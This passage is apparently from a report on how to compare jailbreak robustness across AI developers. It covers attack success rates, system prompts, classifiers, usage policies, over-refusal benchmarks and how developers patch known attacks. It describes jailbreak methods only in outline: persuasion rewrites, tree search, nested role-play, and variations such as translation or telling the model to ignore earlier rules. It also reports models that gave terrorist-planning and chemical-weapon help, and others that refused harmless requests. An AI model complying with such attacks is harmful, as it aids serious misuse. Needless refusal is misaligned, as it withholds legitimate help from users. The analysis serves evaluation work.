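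Age may explain part of Gemini's result. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the latest version in late June, but it could have come out months before Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Age matters over a long enough period, since Timm and colleagues report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's present safeguards are much more robust than those of their earlier models. They tested only one Google model, so readers can't tell from the leaderboard whether its result is typical of the company. The best check would be to run the same attacks on a Claude or GPT model released in the same month as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

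### Reasoning levels and system prompts

The reasoning levels in FAR.AI's test didn't match either. Timm and colleagues ran Gemini and both Groks at the highest level available. They screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium, planning to retest any promising attack at high. They think more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model is more likely to detect a trick. If so, the mismatch put the models that did best at a disadvantage and can't explain their lead.

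That assumption usually seems to hold. In Cisco's test of Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. But when OpenAI tested Claude models in 2025, the models did better in one jailbreak scenario with reasoning turned off.

The limits on answer length also favoured the models that did worse, if they favoured any. A short limit can cut off a harmful answer before it contains enough detail to count as a success. Testing produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini, which had the shortest limit, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the longest. Even under the short limit, Timm and colleagues found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

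System prompts can matter far more, at least for small models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, giving the model a personality such as conscientious or extraverted. None of the prompts were about safety. On Llama 2 7B, one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% with the conscientious personality. On Llama 3.1 8B, a different attack's rate fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

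Park and colleagues tested three attacks on each of seven models. In 18 of those 21 combinations, at least one personality made the attack more successful than under the default settings. No personality was safe or dangerous in general. On Llama 2 7B, a conscientious personality raised the first attack's success rate by 56 points and another's by four, and left the third unchanged. Prompts that people use in practice to assign the model a job or role had similar effects. In an experiment with 15 of them, the changes in success rate ranged from −10 to +50 points, from a baseline of 14%.

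All seven models were older, small and open-weight, and results for current flagships protected by classifiers may vary much less. But the effect is large enough that a comparison should state its system prompts. Otherwise, a reader can't rule out that one model was tested with a developer's carefully written instructions and the other with none.

### A flagship against a small model

In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They wrote 200 requests and took another 180 from the FORTRESS benchmark. Each model received every request in three versions: plain, disguised, and wrapped in nested role-play. The abstract reports attack success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for Mistral Small.

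Opus 4 and Mistral Small aren't in the same tier. Opus 4 was Anthropic's flagship when Kumar and colleagues ran the tests in the second quarter of 2025, while Mistral Small is one of Mistral's smaller models. Kumar and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in safety work "despite comparable capability levels", which is hard to accept for this pair. A better comparison for Mistral Small would be GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's small models, which the study also included.

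The comparison of 2% with 96% also uses Opus 4's lowest rate and Mistral Small's highest. Depending on the type of attack, the rate ranged from 2% to 28% for Opus 4 and from 89% to 96% for Mistral Small. Across all attacks, Kumar and colleagues report rates of 13% and 94%, which is still a gap of 81 percentage points.

Tier can't explain all of that, because larger models also did badly. Nested role-play raised the success rate from 27% to 84% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 86% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which brought both close to Mistral Small. Unlike them, Mistral Small answered at least 89% of the requests even when Kumar and colleagues asked plainly, so most of its score doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

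The outer safeguards probably differed too. Anthropic had deployed its constitutional classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025, according to Timm and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues accessed all the models through APIs, so Opus 4's low score may be largely due to a classifier built to catch these requests. They mainly treat the results as evidence of how well developers had aligned the models themselves.

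The five researchers conclude that robust safety is an achievable engineering goal. The result for Opus 4 shows that a company could protect an expensive flagship model. It's weaker evidence that Mistral could have protected a cheap model the same way, because a classifier raises the cost of a cheap query by a larger percentage. All five work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so benefits when customers think models are unsafe.

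### How much one company's models differ

Even two flagships of similar age can differ for reasons that reveal little about their developers. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, shows how large such differences can be among models from one company. The study tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. In a persuasion attack, an AI attacker rewrote each request once, for example by appealing to authority. In a tree search, it tried several versions, dropped the weak ones and revised the rest based on the target's answers. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five AI judges judged the answer harmful.

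| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, the version it replaced. Chance can't explain this, because with so many requests the 95% interval is about ±0.6 points for Fable 5.1 and ±0.1 for Fable 5. If the two models had come from different companies, a reader could easily have taken the gap as a sign that one company neglected safety.

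The figures suggest a rough test for a gap between developers. Suppose that each company's models vary around the company's own typical rate with standard deviation s, and that a tester picks one model from each of two equally careful companies. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, then 95% of the time the gap will be smaller than:

1.96 × √2 × s

The three persuasion rates have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, which gives a threshold of about 10 points. That threshold is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because three models are far too few to estimate the standard deviation well and rates this close to zero aren't normally distributed. Still, a five-point gap between two developers' flagships on this attack would not be unusual.

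Part of the 18-fold increase may come from a better attacker, because Franco used one attacker model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one against Fable 5.1. He doesn't defend the size of the increase, but he argues that the newer attacker can't have produced all of it. A stronger attacker shouldn't lower the success rate on any subject, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% for Fable 5 to 5.49% for Fable 5.1. He also argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the rates for both types of attack about equally, and writes that the tree-search gap between the two models is exactly zero once unanswered attempts are left out. His table gives 9.74% and 12.07%, so this second argument is weaker than he suggests.

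Persuasion worked seven times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. Both models faced the same attacker, so this ratio is a more reliable measure of the variation within one company.

The three models also have different weaknesses. Across both attacks, 21.9% of attempts to get help with developing software exploits succeeded against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 does best overall whether two or all five of the judges must agree that an attempt succeeded, but the order of the other two models changes. If two judges are enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, attempts succeed three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 4.8.

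The figures differ between versions of the paper, so anyone quoting them should check which version they come from. The first version covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and used a majority vote of three judges. It put the success rate of tree search on Opus 4.8 at 11.51%, compared with 8.52% in the revised version. Comparing the first version's 11.51% with the revised version's 8.75% for Fable 5.1 would make the newer model look clearly more robust, although the two models' success rates are almost equal when the same judges score both.

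A gap between companies should be compared with the variation among each company's own models, ideally on the same test. In Cisco's multi-turn test, attack success rates ranged from 11% to 16% for Anthropic's models and from 12% to 25% for OpenAI's. These ranges overlap, so Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5.4 is weak evidence of a difference between the companies. Gemini 3 Pro, at 73%, was far outside both ranges. The gap FAR.AI found is also much larger than the variation within Anthropic or OpenAI, since none of the four Claude and GPT models had any universal jailbreaks and each of the other three models had at least ten.

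### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of testing the other's models. All the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about either company's current products. The exchange is still useful because both companies explain what made the comparison unequal.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Its main jailbreak test took 60 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies prohibit and put each through about 20 variations, such as translation or an instruction to ignore earlier rules. An automated grader scored how harmful each answer was. The reported score covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts:

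score = average of (1 − harmfulness) over the worst 10% of attempts

OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did slightly better than the two Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, did clearly worse than all four.

OpenAI then manually reviewed many of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors had caused most of the difference between Claude and its own reasoning models. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often missed subtler ones. In one test, a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against families and disabled people from prospective tenants. The grader counted Sonnet 4's outright refusal as resistance, but it counted Opus 4's explanation of how to screen tenants lawfully as a successful jailbreak. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. They also matter more when the score is based on the worst tenth of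 attempts, because a harmless answer that the grader rates as very harmful is likely to fall in that tenth.

Some of the difference was real. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past, and o3 resisted these better. Most of o3's failures involved encoded requests, translations into rare languages or combinations of attacks.

At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues tested the same four OpenAI models alongside Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A Claude-based agent played the user over many turns and could write the system prompt, rather than working from a fixed set of jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4 graded the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. Opus 4 showed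 many of the same behaviours but resisted more. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

In both halves of the exchange, o3 did much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although all three powered ChatGPT at the time. Comparing Anthropic's models with o3 would have shown the two companies about equal, or OpenAI slightly ahead, while using GPT-4.1 instead would have given Anthropic a clear lead.

The two halves also used different settings. OpenAI mostly tested Claude with reasoning on, while Anthropic's agent tested it with extended thinking off. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards on their APIs to keep them from interfering with the tests. Neither says which ones, so readers can't check whether the changes were equivalent. Both companies warn against precise comparisons.

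### Bare models and deployed products

With outer safeguards relaxed, the exchange mainly tested the models' trained refusals, whereas FAR.AI left the developers' usual protections in place. Either approach is reasonable, but they can rank the same two companies in opposite orders. An attack on a deployed product has to get past both the model and whatever surrounds it:

ASR of the product = share of attacks that get past the model × share of those that the outer safeguards miss

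Suppose that 30% of attacks get a harmful answer from company A's model and 10% get one from company B's. A's classifiers miss 5% of those answers, and B's miss 60%. In a test of the models alone, B looks three times as robust as A. In a test of the full products, including the classifiers, attacks succeed 1.5% of the time against A and 6% against B, so A looks four times as robust. The order reverses whenever A's advantage in classifiers (here twelvefold) is larger than B's advantage in model training (here threefold).

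A company that trusts its classifiers to catch requests about weapons might deliberately choose A's approach, training the model itself to refuse less readily so that it answers more legitimate questions. GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example, since it did poorly in OpenAI's test without classifiers but held up in FAR.AI's.

Franco's data show how much the choice can matter even for two models from one company. Under tree search, attacks succeeded 8.52% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5. But many attempts got an empty response, especially from Fable 5, and among those that got an answer, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.13% and 9.74%. Franco takes this to mean that Fable 5 more often declined to engage, but his data don't show whether the model or a classifier around it caused the empty responses. If it was mostly a classifier, Fable 5 was better protected as a product, while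 the models themselves were about equally easy to break once they answered. For persuasion, the gap remained among answered attempts, at 3.07% for Opus 4.8 and 0.69% for Fable 5.

Testing the deployed product is usually a better way to judge investment, because classifiers cost money to build and run, and a test of the bare model leaves out that spending. Testing the bare model is more useful to a customer who will run it without the developer's classifiers, and to anyone asking what would happen if those classifiers failed.

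Even a test through the API doesn't cover every product. ChatGPT can include instructions and safety filters that OpenAI's API lacks, so Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their findings won't carry over to ChatGPT. A company could rank low in an API test and still protect its app's users well. It could also put its best classifiers on the API and weaker ones on the app.

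## Separating what a developer allows from what it fails to block

Two models that match in age, tier and settings can still score differently on a jailbreak test because their developers allow different things. For example, one company might train its model to write stories narrated by a torturer, while another trains its model to decline. If a tester counts every such story as a successful jailbreak, the first company gets the worse score, even though nobody has bypassed a safeguard.

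### Four usage policies

Developers decide for themselves what to prohibit. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a review by the Stanford research centre CRFM, found that ten leading developers all published lists of prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

Four of these policies matter for most comparisons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok, on 14 August. (Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, calls itself SpaceXSI in this policy.) The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks changes to it. Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024.

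| Developer | Cyber security work | Violent fiction | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission, but allows authorised research | No general ban, but bans glorifying or trivialising graphic violence | Bans promoting "hateful behavior" and discrimination |
| OpenAI | Bans breaching other people's systems and "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | No specific ban for adults, but bans violent role-play involving minors | No separate ban, but bans harassment and "hate-based violence" |
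| SpaceXSI | Bans "hacking", with no stated exception for authorised testing | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Google | Bans facilitating phishing and malware | Bans inciting violence, with possible exceptions for art | Bans hate speech, with possible exceptions for education, art and journalism |

Google's entries on violence and hate speech come from a summary by Search Engine Journal. As 9to5Google points out, Google doesn't explain in detail when its exceptions apply.

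All four companies forbid help with terrorism, child sexual exploitation and malicious hacking. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI also specifically forbid help with biological and chemical weapons. Google's broader bans on terrorism and illegal activity should cover these weapons too. The companies differ much more on offensive content.

Security work is difficult to classify because the same request can be allowed or forbidden depending on who owns the target system, which the model usually can't check. A model that writes an exploit for a task with no malicious framing, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's assessment, may be doing what its developer wants. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, the company's safeguards can block work that its policy allows, such as authorised penetration tests, in which someone attacks a system at its owner's request. Security professionals can apply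 for one of three tiers of adjusted access. A developer's attack success rate on cyber requests may therefore be low partly because its safeguards block legitimate work.

A usage policy is only a rough guide to what a model should refuse, because it sets rules for customers. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a separate document, the Model Spec, so the lack of a hate-speech clause in its usage policy doesn't mean OpenAI wants ChatGPT to write hate speech. All four companies also forbid users from circumventing their safeguards, so every jailbreak violates their policies, even if the request is harmless. A reader therefore has to judge the request separately from the method. The relevant policy is the one in force at the time of the test. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in mid-July 2026, a month before the current SpaceXSI policy took effect.

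### Correcting for policy and baseline compliance

A reader who has the test requests and the results for each one can correct for these differences:

1. Sort the requests into those that every developer in the comparison prohibits and those on which they differ.
2. Send each request without a jailbreak to measure baseline compliance.
3. Run the attack with the same number of attempts per request, and calculate how many of the refused requests it unlocks.

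If a model answers a share b of the plain requests and a share s under attack, the added effect of the attack is:

added effect = (s − b) / (1 − b)

The formula assumes that the attack never makes a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. MLCommons' negative resilience gaps show that attacks sometimes do this, so it is better to count the newly answered requests one by one where the data allow.

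In an invented example, developers A and B face the same 200 requests. Both prohibit 120 of them, such as requests for help with nerve agents. The other 80 ask for graphic fiction, which A prohibits and B allows.

| Requests answered | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited by both (120), plain | 6 | 6 |
| Prohibited by both (120), under attack | 24 | 24 |
| Graphic fiction (80), plain | 8 | 72 |
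| Graphic fiction (80), under attack | 16 | 76 |
| All requests (200), plain | 14 (7%) | 78 (39%) |
| All requests (200), under attack | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) |

B's overall attack success rate is two and a half times A's, but the entire gap comes from fiction that B meant to allow. On the requests that both companies prohibit, the models are equally robust. Each model refused 114 of these in plain form, and the attack got each model to comply with 18 of those, or about 16%.

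Subtracting the baseline without sorting the requests would also mislead. A's rate rises by 13 percentage points under attack and B's by 11. B looks slightly more robust because it already answers nearly all the fiction requests, so the attack can add few more.

Complying with prohibited requests when there is no attack is a safety failure too, and subtracting this baseline can make a very weak model look safer than it is. Mistral Small, for example, answered most of Kumar and colleagues' weapons requests without any attack. A high baseline on such requests means that the defence is missing, while a large increase under attack means that the defence exists but fails.

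Treating a request as prohibited only if every model refuses it, regardless of the written policies, would exclude the requests that a poorly defended model answers.

### How benchmark makers chose their requests

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, faced this problem when it ranked models on 1,000 human-written prompts for *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard it retired in January 2025. It acknowledged that companies are likely to define harm differently. A dating app, for example, might allow sexual role-play that would be inappropriate elsewhere.

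Scale AI's solution was to grade the answers as not harmful, low harm or high harm, and rank models only on the number of high-harm answers. For low harm, it tried to follow the median position among developers. Conspiracy theories, graphic violence and sexualised content could never count as more than low harm. High harm covered answers "likely to be considered harmful by any standard", such as hate speech and harm to children.

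Ranking developers by high harm alone is a sensible way to keep disputes about fiction out of the comparison, but what counts as high harm is debatable. Scale AI treated hate speech as harmful by any standard, yet neither OpenAI nor SpaceXSI bans it separately in its current usage policy. A company can therefore still rank lower because of a policy choice.

Timm and colleagues tried to avoid disputed requests. For the technical half of their requests, they left out any that would become harmless without the stated intention. For instance, asking how to get a gun to shoot into a crowd can be shortened to asking how to get a gun. Two outside experts rated each technical request on whether it was scientifically reasonable, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether it could be reworded to sound innocent.

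The team also asked the four flagship models whether a responsible AI assistant should refuse each of the 360 requests. All but one of the 1,440 ratings were "harmful"; Grok 4.5 rated one explosives request as safe.

That near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Timm and colleagues counted a rating as "harmful" if it was blocked or refused. Anthropic's systems had blocked all the plain requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model generated anything, so many or all of Claude's ratings may be blocks. The models also rated only harmful requests, so a model that labeled everything harmful would have passed. A model's answer about what a responsible assistant should do also isn't the same as its developer's policy.

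The baseline results are more convincing. Timm and colleagues sent each model every request ten times without a jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten responses qualified. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

A permissive policy can't explain Gemini's poor result on the leaderboard. Gemini refused nearly everything when asked plainly, yet 231 expert-built attacks were universal on it. A permissive policy doesn't explain much of Grok's result either. Grok gave 15 answers when asked plainly, and seven of them were to radiological and nuclear requests, the most in any domain. To count as universal in that domain, an attack had to work on at least 54 of the 72 requests, so at least 47 of its successes had to be on requests that Grok had refused all ten times it was asked plainly.

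### Over-refusal as the price of strictness

A company can lower its attack success rate by refusing anything that resembles a dangerous topic, but it will then refuse legitimate requests too. The leaderboard from Timm and colleagues doesn't score over-refusal, so Claude Fable 5's perfect record on plain requests doesn't show how often its safeguards would refuse legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers.

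*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial requests with a harmless one on a similar topic. In a pair about a 1950 robbery in Boston, the adversarial request asks for a modern retelling that elaborates on how the robbers disable today's security systems, while the harmless one asks only for an account of the event. The pairs are meant to make comparisons fairer between models with different thresholds for refusing. The benchmark excludes cyberattacks, partly because harmful requests in that area are hard to separate from legitimate ones.

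The table shows results for some of the 2024 and 2025 models on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard. The risk score, from 0 to 100, measures how much potentially harmful content a model's answers contain.

| Model | Risk score under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
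| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.7 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score in the table, but it refused a fifth of the harmless requests, so its low score probably partly reflects general strictness. Strictness explains the other gaps less well. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about the same share of harmless requests, yet Gemini's risk score was two and a half times as high. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than o3 on both measures, so o3 was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

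Slightly newer models show a similar pattern. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from a Stanford test suite as of November 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both scored 0.97 out of 1 on XSTest, which checks for over-refusal using harmless requests that seem harmful. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. Grok 4's low HarmBench score therefore came with no measurable gain in helpfulness. However, all six models in the comparison scored at least 0.95 on XSTest, so the test may be too easy to reveal over-refusal in specialised subjects.

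Scores by subject suggest that permissive rules about offensive content are not the main reason for Grok's low scores. If they were, Grok 4 should trail GPT-5 most on content safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), that gap is the narrowest of the four categories (0.51 to 0.83), while the gap on system and operational risks is much wider (0.30 to 0.98). The other categories may contain disputed requests too, because the benchmark draws its categories from a wide range of government and company rules. The order of the two leading companies also depends on the subject, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-5 on content safety (0.88 to 0.83) but behind it on system and operational risks (0.81 to 0.98).

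### Refusals in biology

Biology has the most detailed measurements that cover both harmful and legitimate requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 542 requests built by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the requests and sorted them by who should receive an answer.

| Set | Requests | Who should receive an answer |
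|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens | 249 | No general user |
| Dual-use biomedical research, such as general methods of virus engineering | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related biology, including harmless questions about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues sent each request ten times to 52 models from ten developers, without jailbreaks. They counted any substantive answer as compliance, even one with warnings, and didn't check its accuracy. BioTIER therefore measures baseline compliance under SecureBio's policy for general users. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the benchmark, results on these single messages don't establish robustness to adaptive, multi-turn attacks.

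Refusal rates for the 398 requests in the two restricted sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this range may reflect disagreement with SecureBio's policy. A developer that wanted to restrict the catastrophic requests but let everyone ask about dual-use research would score only 63% if its model refused all 249 catastrophic requests and answered the rest.

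A policy of answering dual-use requests could largely explain GPT-5.5's score of 67% in May 2026, but it can't fully explain the score of 52% in July. Even if GPT-5.5 answered every dual-use request, a score that low means it also answered an average of about 41 of the 249 catastrophic ones.

Marshall and colleagues do not name one theme among the catastrophic requests, in which most models answered every request. The researchers call this a blind spot. Developers may have overlooked the topic, but because nearly all of them allow it, they may instead disagree that it is so dangerous. Only ten of the 398 restricted requests were refused by every model in at least seven of ten attempts, so little of the test would remain if readers sorted requests by the models' behaviour instead of by written policy.

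The choice of requests can greatly change a baseline. On 2 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 26% of BioTIER's restricted requests. FAR.AI tested the same model that week and got no answers to its 72 plain biology requests, even with ten attempts at each. FAR.AI's graders required more harmful detail, which explains some of the difference, but its team had also tried to exclude requests with a plausible legitimate use.

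The strictest models refused more harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the related-biology requests and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while most of the 52 models answered over 98%. But the refusals were concentrated on topics that border on risky ones, and SecureBio deliberately chose 10 of the 24 harmless themes from those topics. An ordinary biology student would probably get far fewer refusals than these scores suggest.

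Models also differ in how much usefulness they lose to stricter safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that safety and usefulness are "not a one-for-one trade". Its best example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusal rate for restricted requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between two runs in 2026, while the share of harmless requests it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the restricted requests in May and still answered more than 95% of the harmless ones.

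Some of the differences look like deliberate policy. Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, which tended to refuse only the more practical ones. But policy can't explain all the differences among Anthropic's own models, because the same usage policy covers Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused only 41.1% of the restricted requests. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's decision to concentrate its strongest protections on its most capable models. According to AISI, developers' safeguards are strongest in biology, so BioTIER scores are a poor guide to how they handle fraud or hate speech.

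### What a permissive policy reveals

One could object that these corrections are too lenient on permissive companies. Choosing to allow something dangerous is also a safety decision, and a company could improve its corrected score by no longer prohibiting whatever its model fails to refuse. If a developer allowed anyone to ask its model how to make a virus more transmissible, classifying those requests as "contested" would hide an alarming policy.

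A company's policies belong in a judgement of its priorities, but they are evidence of something different from a failed defence. Allowing dangerous requests shows what risks the company is willing to accept. If its model gives forbidden answers under attack, the company either hasn't spent enough to enforce its own rules or has spent the money badly. A company can have one problem without the other, since it might enforce reckless rules perfectly.

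A permissive rule's value as evidence depends on what it allows. A developer can allow violent fiction and still be very careful about biological weapons, and it may allow exploit development because defenders need it. Allowing detailed help with dangerous pathogens is much harder to justify, so it would be stronger evidence of careless priorities.

General statements of principle are less useful. OpenAI writes of "maximizing your control" over its tools, and SpaceXSI aims to "maximize your control" over its service, yet their models performed very differently on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

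The steps a company takes to accurately distinguish legitimate use from misuse are more revealing. Anthropic runs programmes through which security and life-science professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case. Checking applicants takes staff time, but it allows a company to stay strict with the public without refusing every expert. Over-refusal is a more ambiguous sign of investment. A company that turns away legitimate users gives up some usefulness for safety, but it may also be saving the cost of building a more precise classifier.

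## Allowing for patches of known attacks

A developer can retrain a classifier, add a filter or adjust a hosted model without changing the name customers see, so a jailbreak score describes the product only on the date it was tested. A low success rate for published attacks is also ambiguous, because the developer may have blocked only those prompts and left the underlying weakness in place.

### Scores that change under the same name

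The best evidence of such changes comes from BioTIER, SecureBio's set of biology requests. Marshall and colleagues ran it on four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same requests and graders. The table shows the share of restricted requests that each model refused.

| Model | May | 2 July | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
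| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |

Gemini ranked last of the four in May and second in July. Anyone comparing Google with OpenAI would have reached opposite conclusions a few weeks apart.

Chance can't explain this. With ten independent attempts at each of the 398 restricted requests, random variation would move a score by more than 2.2 points in at most 5% of reruns.

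In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter at the API, but in July nearly all of them did. Google seems to have added a new filter. SecureBio says scores can change from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying their system-level safeguards.

The drops for Grok and GPT-5.5 are harder to explain. Both models already answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless questions in May, so loosening a filter would have done little to reduce over-refusal on those questions. It may still have helped some researchers, because BioTIER counts legitimate dual-use questions as restricted.

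These are changes in baseline compliance, but a new filter can also affect jailbreak tests. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June, the same week as the second BioTIER run, and found no universal jailbreak in biology using random attacks. The same attacks might have worked better in May.

### What a patch blocks

Developers can find published attacks as easily as attackers can, so Timm and colleagues adapted them instead of using exact copies. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users vote on jailbreaks and listed the most popular near the top. A developer that blocked the wording of the top 50 would do well on any test that copied prompts from the site, but an attacker could still succeed with a rewritten version.

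The best-documented recent patch is for Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after its release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

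That figure covers "the specific technique" in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for variants, so readers can't tell how well the fix works against them. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also argues that the jailbreak was minor, because every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

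Later tests of Fable 5 used the patched version. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, notes this about its own August ranking, which Fable 5 led. FAR.AI's leaderboard also reflects the patched version, since its team tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July.

Some patches do generalise beyond the attack they were made for. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposed that developers rely on adapting quickly to new jailbreaks. It also introduced the idea of judging defences by how quickly they adapt, and provided a benchmark for doing so. Its method takes a few examples of a new jailbreak, automatically generates many similar ones, and retrains a classifier on them. This substantially reduced the success rate of both similar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. These benchmark results may not carry over to a commercial product,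 but they suggest that a developer can often broaden a narrow patch by training on variations of the prompt it received as well as the prompt itself.

Studies that rerun old attacks on newer models usually can't separate the two kinds of patch. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods worked less often on newer models, which it attributes to better safety training. But the developers of the newer models had more time to study those methods, and the success rates could also have fallen if the developers had trained against these 11 attacks and little else.

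### How long fixes take

No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to retest the same jailbreaks on several developers' hosted models and record how long each developer took to fix them. 0DIN scans models repeatedly with stored attacks, but in September 2026 it listed 40 scans of 26 models, so at most 14 scans were repeats. Its rankings don't show when a developer learned of each attack.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) comes closest to comparing developers, though it covers a different kind of flaw, which lets an eavesdropper infer the topic of an encrypted chat from patterns in network traffic. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to fix it or never replied. Because only the months are known, OpenAI and xAI could each have taken from one to three months.

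This record would be a poor guide to how developers respond to jailbreak reports. xAI was among the fastest to fix the leak, but in October 2025 it sent only an automated reply when Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak. His report included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies may stay silent for legal reasons, since a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues them. An unanswered report is still a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that nobody worked on the problem.

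Even in the Fable 5 case, it's unclear exactly how long the patch took to develop. The model returned about 18 days after the government's order, but Anthropic may have finished the classifier earlier, and its account doesn't include the date it first heard of the technique.

Fixes are much better documented for ordinary software than for jailbreaks. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of security flaws to software vendors, gives them 120 days to produce a fix and publishes the dates of each report and release. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, used such dates to check whether fixes had become slower or faster and found no noticeable change. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish similar statistics for jailbreaks, including how long fixes take for each model.

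### What fast patching requires

A developer can't fix a jailbreak quickly unless someone finds it and reports it to the right team. The team then has to confirm that the jailbreak works, change a safeguard, and check that the change doesn't block too many legitimate users. Separate classifiers help because a developer can retrain them without retraining the main model.

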